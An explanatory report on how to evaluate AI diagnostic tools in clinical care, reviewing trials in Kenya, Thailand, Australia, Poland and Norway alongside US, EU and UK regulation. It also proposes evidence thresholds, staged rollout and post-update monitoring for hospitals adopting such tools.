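News reports gave different figures for treatment failures. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, 2.2% and 2.0%. Both reports are correct, but their figures suggest effects in opposite directions.

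The adjustment allows for differences between clinics and between individual clinicians. The two groups were about the same size overall but very uneven within each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If more treatments fail at some clinics regardless of what the clinicians do, the group with more patients there will look worse without the adjustment.

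An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients seen with it came from clinic A. Something similar probably happened in Kenya, although Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. A few busy clinicians with unusually many failures could have had the same effect.

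The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it depends on a statistical model and only about 100 failures in each group. Researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other group. If many of those patients did badly, the true result would be less favorable to the tool.

### Better notes, and good advice that clinicians did not use

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the recorded diagnosis and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. Both results are statistically clear and agree with the 2025 study, but they share its weakness because the panel judged only what clinicians wrote.

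The tool made little difference to several decisions that researchers could check more directly. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% for clinicians without it. Both groups were about equally likely to use antibiotics correctly and to refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. Some of these comparisons involved only one or two hundred patients, so they could easily have missed an improvement.

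The panel also examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%, and was neutral about the rest. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' responses justified.

At least 289 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who followed only part of the advice. Clinicians who followed it fully or ignored it gave only 427 responses, so even if the panel had disapproved of all of those, 289 would remain.

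Experiments with planted errors focus on clinicians who follow bad advice. At Penda, clinicians seem to have failed to use good advice much more often than they followed bad advice. However, the panel may have judged them too harshly, because it had only the records, while the clinicians saw the patients. In the 2025 survey, one user complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited up all medication.

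Even a small share of bad advice can affect many visits. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, and at the end of the 2025 study about 35% of visits with the tool began with a red alert. If 35% of all visits produced one red alert each, and 4.2% of those alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, Penda's clinicians would see almost 6,000 unsafe or inappropriate alerts a year.

The panel's audit covered only red alerts, so it could not show how often the tool gave a mistake a green check mark. The 2025 study gives some idea. Reviewers found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was red, 35.3% where it was yellow and 20.5% where it was green. Errors were less common when the rating was green, but by the reviewers' standards about one green diagnosis in five was still wrong or seriously incomplete.

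### Did patients benefit?

Clinicians wrote better notes and plans, but the trial did not show that their patients did better. The estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Because that range includes zero, a skeptic can say that the trial does not justify a claim of benefit.

It is also possible that the tool helped patients too little, or too slowly, for this trial to detect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate is a smaller reduction of about five failures per 1,000 patients, or 23%. By the standard sample-size formula, with the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician, confirming a reduction of that size would take roughly 40,000 patients.

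There are good reasons to expect a small effect. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham that much of primary care deals with conditions that get better on their own, so even an improvement in reasoning may change few outcomes. Clinicians also ignored much of the advice, and those without the tool may have picked up ideas from colleagues who had it. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, which leaves less room for improvement than at an average clinic.

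A few patients may benefit greatly without affecting the average. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

The argument for a slow benefit is weaker. Fourteen days is too short to detect strokes prevented by better treatment of high blood pressure, but clinicians with the tool did not diagnose or treat high blood pressure more often, so a delayed benefit would have to come from other conditions. The trial's estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

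A small benefit seems more likely than a small harm, but Penda could not honestly advertise the tool as proven to improve patients' health. It could say that independent physicians rated decisions more highly when its clinicians had the tool.

The trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, and its discussion section warns against treating the lack of observed differences as evidence of equal safety. That warning is more accurate than the abstract, which states that the tool "was safe". Fourteen patients died or went to the hospital in the group with the tool, compared with 17 in the other group. The odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with the tool cutting these events by two-thirds or nearly doubling them.

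Reviewers did not attribute any serious event among the 4,693 patients to the tool. By the same calculation as for an error-free usability test, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 in 10,000. At 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 250 patients seriously harmed. The real number may well be zero, and the upper limit assumes that reviewers would have recognized any harm the tool caused.

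A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions, according to Agweyu and colleagues. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, gave Michigan Public a figure of about 139,000. The researchers considered extending the trial for this purpose but decided it would cost too much and be too hard to organize.

### Images the software rejects

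A tool that performs well in an accuracy study may still be difficult to use in a clinic. An early example is Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand, where the nurses photographed patients' eyes and uploaded the images.

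In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough. The software directed patients with rejected images to a specialist, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. Some of these patients faced a long journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections also delayed waiting patients.

Rejecting a blurred image is safer than guessing, but it means the accuracy figures cover only the images the software accepts. Suppose 100 people with the disease attend, and the software rejects the images of 21 and detects the disease in 90% of the other 79. It has found 71 of the 100 cases. The 21 people whose images were rejected will be diagnosed only if they travel to the specialist.

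### Faster readings with unknown accuracy

In *Towards human-AI collaboration in radiology*, Hua, Petrina and colleagues evaluated qXR, a commercial tool for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays, at an Australian imaging company. They studied its accuracy, usability and effect on reading times.

On 126 X-rays, about half from patients with tuberculosis, qXR had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, compared with 95% and 81% for an experienced radiologist. qXR's results just meet the World Health Organization's minimums of 90% and 70%. One more missed case or false alarm would have put it below the standard. The confidence intervals, 80% to 96% for sensitivity and 58% to 81% for specificity, extend well below both minimums.

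The six radiologists interviewed were very satisfied with the software. The results loaded automatically beside the original X-ray, and learning to use them took minutes. Most did not mind that the software could not explain its conclusions, and one compared using it to driving a car without knowing how the engine works. But one said that nobody had told the radiologists what they were supposed to do with the tool. Five of the six were at least 65, so younger colleagues with less experience might use it differently.

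After the company introduced qXR, the average time to report a normal X-ray fell by about four minutes, while the average for abnormal ones rose by 15. Hua and colleagues interpret this as a useful shift of attention toward patients who need it. However, the average for abnormal X-rays before qXR comes from only 18 cases. One radiologist later averaged 55 minutes, possibly because they left cases open during interruptions. The share of X-rays in the abnormal group also rose from 0.1% to 1.3%, so the groups before and after may not be comparable.

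The drop for normal X-rays rests on far more cases, but it may not be an improvement. Radiologists may have saved time on X-rays that really were normal, or they may have looked less carefully because the software had marked them as normal. At a sensitivity of 90%, qXR misses one in ten patients with tuberculosis. Hua and colleagues raised the possibility of less careful reading but did not measure how accurate the radiologists were with the tool.

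### False alarms and conditional trust

Radiologists can also come to dislike a tool they use every day. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a US network that uses software to mark possible bleeding in the brain. Only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 33.8% said the time they spent on them outweighed the benefits. In their comments, they blamed many of the alarms on harmless calcium deposits and image artifacts. Some said the result arrived after they had finished reading the scan.

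Where few patients have the disease, radiologists may see so many false alarms that they think the software is inaccurate, even though it performs as its manufacturer promised.

About half of the radiologists (50.8%) said they trusted the software when it agreed with them, and 3.1% said they trusted it when it disagreed. If they behave this way, the software can rarely correct a mistake, because a radiologist who has overlooked a small bleed benefits only if she takes the disagreement seriously. But a radiologist can distrust a mark and still look at it, and 35.4% thought the software made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift.

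Only 6.2% said they looked less carefully at scans the software had cleared. Del Gaizo and colleagues warn that radiologists may be reluctant to admit this, and that the survey did not measure what they actually did. Researchers in the Nottingham mammography experiment measured reading directly and found that sensitivity fell sharply on cancers the tool had missed. The survey is good evidence that false alarms annoyed the radiologists, but it cannot show how many bleeds they missed or caught because of the software.

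### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use a tool for months may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI software to highlight adenomas. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

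One doctor told The Hospitalist that his own detection rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset. That is true of an individual, because the 19 doctors did 1,443 colonoscopies, only about 40 each per period. With so few, chance alone would often move a doctor's rate by seven percentage points. But for the whole group, a drop of six points would happen by chance only about one time in 100, if we treat the colonoscopies as independent.

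A more serious objection is that other changes at the centers may have contributed to the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* against concluding that AI alone caused it. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so it cannot separate these explanations.

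Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no clear loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three phases. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, so the software helped them while they had it. After adjustment, neither group's last rate differed clearly from its first.

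The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Even a temporary loss would matter in a hospital where doctors use the software most days and it sometimes fails.

The Norwegian trial also cannot rule out a substantial loss. For experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval is a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors began the last phase an average of 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss. Three of these seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

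Clinicians might also learn from routine use. In the 2025 study of AI Consult, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. But a mistake here means something the model flagged, so clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that triggered fewer red alerts. Penda did not take the tool away afterwards, so nobody knows how they would have done without it.

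Loss of skill would make a tool's errors more dangerous, because the clinician is the only safeguard against them. It would also distort later evaluations. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before a hospital buys the software. Two years later, they find them in 33% with the software and 22% without it. Comparing those two rates would show an 11-point improvement from the software, although the detection rate with it is only 5 points higher than before the hospital bought it.

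## The evidence to require before a tool is trusted for diagnosis

A hospital needs evidence for six separate claims before it trusts a diagnostic tool. The limits in this table are suggestions, and each hospital should set its own before it sees any results.

| Claim | Study that can support it | Minimum useful result | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians can operate it | Simulated-use test of the finished product, with at least 15 people from each group of users | Nobody makes a dangerous error that a better design could prevent | Users open the wrong record or misread a message, and the maker has not fixed the cause and retested |
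| Its output is right often enough in these patients | Accuracy study of consecutive patients, with true diagnoses established independently of the tool | Sensitivity and specificity meet preset limits, even at the lower ends of their confidence intervals | Either lower end is below its limit, or the tool misses many cases in an important group |
| Clinicians catch its errors | Seeded-error test, with a comparison group working without the tool | At the error rate from the accuracy study, clinicians make fewer dangerous mistakes with the tool than without it | Bad advice causes more dangerous mistakes than good advice prevents |
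| Decisions improve | Reader study, then a randomized comparison in a clinic, with reviewers who don't know who used the tool | Clinicians make more correct decisions with the tool, and the interval excludes no difference | The interval includes no difference, or only notes and ratings improve |
| Patients are no worse off, or do better | Randomized trial that follows patients | No worse: the interval excludes the largest increase in harm the hospital would accept. Better: it excludes no difference | The interval includes an unacceptable increase in harm |
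| All this stays true after updates | Retest on stored cases before each update, then regular checks against true diagnoses | The new version meets the original limits | It falls below a limit, or the hospital does not know which version it is running |

The international standard IEC 62366-1 and FDA's human factors guidance cover only the first row.

Strong evidence about patients can make up for missing evidence higher in the table. If a large trial shows that fewer patients came to harm with the tool, the hospital does not need to know exactly how often clinicians caught its errors, because the trial's results already include any harm from the errors they missed. This applies only if the hospital has similar patients and uses the same version of the tool in the same way. Evidence about decisions cannot replace evidence about patients. In the trial of AI Consult by Agweyu and colleagues,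 clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses, but treatment failures did not differ significantly.

Showing that patients are no worse off with a tool also requires a different result from showing that they do better. Suppose a hospital would accept at most two extra injuries per 1,000 patients. If a trial's interval runs from six fewer injuries to one more, the trial has shown that patients are no worse off by that standard, but not that they do better. If the interval runs from six fewer to four more, the trial has shown neither, even though its best estimate favors the tool.

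### Where usability belongs in early clinical studies

DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a guideline for reporting the first small studies in which an AI tool influences the care of real patients. These studies come after tests on stored data and before large trials, much like early drug trials. More than 100 experts, including clinicians, engineers, regulators and patient representatives, helped choose its 17 AI-specific reporting items and ten general ones.

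Two of the 17 items cover human factors. Under these, researchers report how they tested usability, who took part, what the results were and how users' performance changed with practice. Under other items, they report which version of the tool they tested, how often clinicians used it, how often and why clinicians disagreed with it, what errors occurred and whether any patients were harmed. A paper that gave only a SUS score would not address most of the checklist.

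Usability needs testing at this stage even if the tool has done well in simulation. At Penda, for example, clinicians got AI Consult's advice too late when many people were using the system at once, a problem earlier tests had not shown.

DECIDE-AI does not require a comparison group, because the small studies it covers can rarely show whether care improved. Researchers may also change the tool partway through if they report what they changed and when. This lets them fix an alert that nobody notices, but changing the tool during a large trial would make it unclear which version had produced the result.

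Other guidelines cover the studies before and after this stage. STARD-AI, for accuracy studies, adds 18 new or modified items to the STARD 2015 checklist, according to Sounderajah and colleagues. Under it, researchers describe their datasets, how they evaluated the AI and whether it might be biased against some groups. CONSORT-AI, for randomized trials, includes items on the version of the AI, how its output contributed to decisions, any analysis of its errors and what happened to poor-quality inputs. Reporting on poor-quality inputs matters for software like Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand, which rejected 21% of images.

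Li and Wang recommend all three guidelines for thyroid AI but warn that completing a checklist does not guarantee that a tool is clinically useful. For example, a researcher could honestly complete a checklist for a study that used 30 hand-picked cases.

### What US law requires

Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device usually reaches the US market by one of three routes. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. De Novo review is for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. A usability study alone would not be enough for a new diagnostic algorithm on any of these routes, because it cannot show how well the algorithm performs. Such a study might be the main new evidence if a manufacturer changed only the screen.

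Some diagnostic software needs no FDA review. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on January 29, explains the four conditions Congress set for such software. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms and individual test results, and support recommendations to health professionals rather than patients. It must also let professionals review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

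An AI tool that reads X-rays therefore remains a device. But FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and lab values, if it meets the other conditions and a professional makes the final decision. Urgency also matters, so FDA would leave alone a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from ordinary records, but not one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. In an emergency, a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the program's reasoning, and FDA notes that automation bias increases.

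FDA says some developers may need usability tests to find out whether professionals can review the basis for a recommendation. A developer could therefore lawfully sell exempt software with a usability study but without showing FDA an accuracy study. FDA recommends that such developers describe their validation results to users, but the guidance is not binding.

Clinicians who can review a tool's reasoning can also still miss its errors. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had the full written cases, yet those who received planted errors scored 14 points lower than those who did not. A hospital that buys exempt software should therefore ask for more evidence itself, since no regulator has checked the software.

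Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that critics of the previous (2022) version of this guidance thought FDA was restricting useful software without a basis in the statute. FDA has also withdrawn its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). FDA withdrew it on January 7, but the decision-support guidance of January 29 still lists the 2017 document among FDA's existing policies.

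### What EU and UK law require

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to assess clinical data on a device's safety and performance, a process called clinical evaluation. For most diagnostic software, an independent organization called a notified body must also check that the device meets the rules. Because manufacturers have to reduce the risk of use errors, a usability study can supply part of the evidence, but not all of it.

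Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will add requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI. Developers will have to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it.

These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A European Parliament summary gives August 2, 2028, as the new date for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, and the law firm Freshfields lists medical devices among them. The requirements could still change, because the European Commission has proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

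A usability study could show that clinicians understand the instructions and can find the button that overrides the AI. But clinicians can be aware of automation bias and still follow wrong advice. A seeded-error test, which deliberately includes wrong AI advice to see whether clinicians catch it, would be much better evidence of effective oversight, although Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require one.

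In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also require a clinical evaluation, so a usability study alone would not be enough for a diagnostic device. The EU's AI Act does not apply there. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes an October 2026 conference where UK and US regulators discussed their efforts to develop frameworks better suited to generative AI.

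### How much evidence is proportionate

Not every tool needs a large trial. In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on AI that produces content such as text. It proposes judging risk by how independently a tool acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy.

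Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives FDA examples in which advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low-risk, while advice on whether to go to the hospital with chest pain is high-risk, even though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that tools for patients may need stricter controls than tools for clinicians because patients have less of the knowledge needed to recognize errors.

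A rough calculation shows how much the stakes and the chance to check matter:

> injuries after wrong output = patients × P(tool wrong) × P(clinician ends wrong, given tool wrong) × P(injury, given wrong diagnosis)

Suppose two tools are each wrong about 500 of 10,000 patients. The first suggests causes of a rash to a doctor who will see the patient again in a week. Doctors misdiagnose half of those 500 cases, and 1% of the misdiagnoses cause lasting injury, so two or three patients are injured. The second tells emergency doctors whether a stroke patient has bleeding in the brain. These doctors misdiagnose 90% of their 500 cases, and 20% of the misdiagnoses cause lasting injury, so 90 patients are injured. Some of these patients would have been misdiagnosed without either tool, but the difference is large enough to justify requiring much more evidence for the stroke tool.

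FDA's paper lists five ways to test a tool clinically after benchmarking it. Researchers can run it on past patients' data, run it in the background without showing anyone its output (a shadow deployment), try it with actors who play patients, have clinicians judge its output on real cases, or conduct a prospective study, which FDA says not every device would need. An accuracy study and a small live study may well be enough for the rash tool. A shadow deployment would be a safe way to measure the stroke tool's accuracy, but it could not show how doctors respond to the output, because they would not see it.

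The paper has drawn more than 500 comments with very different advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Does waiting for evidence cost lives?

Delaying approval of a good tool may harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay access to beneficial tools and discourage investment. This argument is serious because diagnostic errors already harm many people, but it assumes that the tool works, which the studies are meant to test.

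Suppose a group of hospitals treats 100,000 patients a year, and 1,000 of them suffer serious harm from a wrong diagnosis. The hospitals think there is a 60% chance that a new tool would prevent 300 of these injuries a year and a 40% chance that it would cause 300 more. If they introduce it everywhere, they can expect to prevent 60 injuries a year on average (0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 300). If they test it for a year and keep it only if it helps, they can expect to prevent 180 a year on average after the test (0.6 × 300).

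Waiting therefore results in 60 more injuries in the first year but 120 fewer in each later year, so the injuries prevented make up for the extra ones six months after the trial ends. The hospitals can halve the number of extra injuries by giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of patients during the trial, which shortens the six months to three.

A trial is harder to justify if earlier studies have already made a benefit very likely. At a 95% chance of benefit, even the trial that gives half the patients the tool adds 135 injuries and prevents only 15 in each later year. It would take nine years to prevent as many injuries as it added, and few AI models stay in use that long. These figures assume that the trial gives a clear answer and that nobody would discover any harm from the tool without it.

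Trials are less valuable when models change quickly. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled patients between April and July 2025, and the journal accepted their paper in June 2026, by which time the trial's model, GPT-4o, was old. If a hospital replaces the model two months after a trial ends and has learned nothing that applies to the new one, the trial was not worth its cost.

Some of what researchers learn usually still applies when the model is replaced, though. The Kenyan trial showed that clinicians often failed to use good advice, and a more accurate model would not help a clinician who ignores its advice. The hospital can measure the new model's accuracy on stored cases in days, then repeat the seeded-error test if the output looks different or the model fails in new ways.

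Hospitals can also release a tool in stages. They can first run it in the background, then give it to a few closely supervised clinicians, and expand its use only if the results are good.

Suppose a state let an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of creams and gels. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

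Having a physician review the first 100 decisions, and then 500, would probably be proportionate for acne, but those numbers would be too small for a dangerous disease. If the physician found no unacceptable decisions among the first 100, the true rate could still be about 3%. If there were still none after 500, it could be 0.6%, or 6 in every 1,000 patients.

### Updates and monitoring

US manufacturers can ask FDA to authorize future updates in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that manufacturers can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. Li and Wang give the example of Koios DS, a program for reading ultrasound images whose July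 2026 version has such a plan. They point out that a plan does not allow a device to keep learning without restriction after release.

If a company builds a tool on another developer's LLM, that developer may change the model. The hospital should find out whether the tool uses a fixed version and who will tell the hospital about changes.

In its discussion paper, FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favors this. It argues that a study before release captures one version at one moment, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics advises device manufacturers, who would save money under such a policy, but it is right that no study before release can reveal every failure.

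Relying on monitoring to catch a faulty update exposes patients to errors while the data accumulate. Suppose an update doubles a tool's error rate from 5% to 10%, and a hospital establishes the true diagnosis for 50 randomly chosen patients a month. The hospital would need about 150 patients, or three months of data, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If it uses the tool for 3,000 patients a month, the update will have produced about 450 extra wrong outputs by then. Running the new version on stored cases could have revealed the problem before it affected any patients.

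Testing on stored cases cannot detect problems caused by a new scanner or a change in the patients, so the hospital also needs to monitor the tool in use. It needs to follow up patients whom the tool cleared, too. Li and Wang recommend that the hospital and the manufacturer agree before release on which results will trigger an alert and how to return to the previous version.

Hospitals should not assume that the FDA will do this monitoring. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that some of the agency's ideas for controls after release may require new legal powers.

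### A tool with a SUS score of 82

Suppose a developer offers a US hospital an LLM-based program that suggests diagnoses for emergency patients with chest pain. Twelve clinicians have tried it and given it an average SUS score of 82, with a standard deviation of 12.

The 95% confidence interval for the usability score runs from about 74 to 90, so similar clinicians would probably find the program easier to use than an average product. That is a good reason to keep evaluating it, but it doesn't show that the program is accurate, that doctors would catch its mistakes or that patients would be safer. Asking 120 clinicians instead of 12 would narrow the interval to about 80 to 84 but still wouldn't show any of these things.

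The hospital should next ask the developer for:

- proof of FDA authorization for emergency patients, because software for such urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption;
- the report of the simulated-use test, including every failed task;
- accuracy results for the current version in patients like the hospital's own, with missed heart attacks and other dangerous conditions listed separately.

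If the answers are satisfactory, the hospital can run the program in the background. If 10% of its chest-pain patients have a dangerous condition, the hospital needs about 1,390 consecutive patients, about 139 of them with such a condition, to estimate the program's sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points. It follows up every patient, including those sent home.

Suppose the program flags 122 of the 139 patients (88%) and misses 17. The doctors, who cannot see its output, miss ten. The program flagged eight of those ten, so it could have helped up to eight patients. But the doctors correctly diagnosed 15 of the 17 patients it missed, and they might have missed some of these if they had trusted the program.

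| | Program flagged the condition | Program missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors found it | 114 | 15 |
| Doctors missed it | 8 | 2 |

The program would do net good if doctors accepted six of the eight helpful suggestions and were misled about only three of the other 15 patients. It would do net harm if they accepted all eight but were misled about ten. The hospital can find out which is more likely by running a seeded-error test that includes those 15 cases, with doctors who have not seen them. It should also count false alarms.

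If that test goes well, a small live study should come next, reported according to DECIDE-AI, with a senior doctor reviewing every case where the program and the treating doctor disagree. The hospital can then randomly assign some doctors to use the program and compare missed diagnoses and patient injuries between them and colleagues working without it. One hospital will probably see too few serious injuries to measure a difference, so it should join with others or look for a trial in similar patients. The contract should require notice of every update and give the hospital time to run its 1,390 stored cases through the new version before the emergency department uses it.
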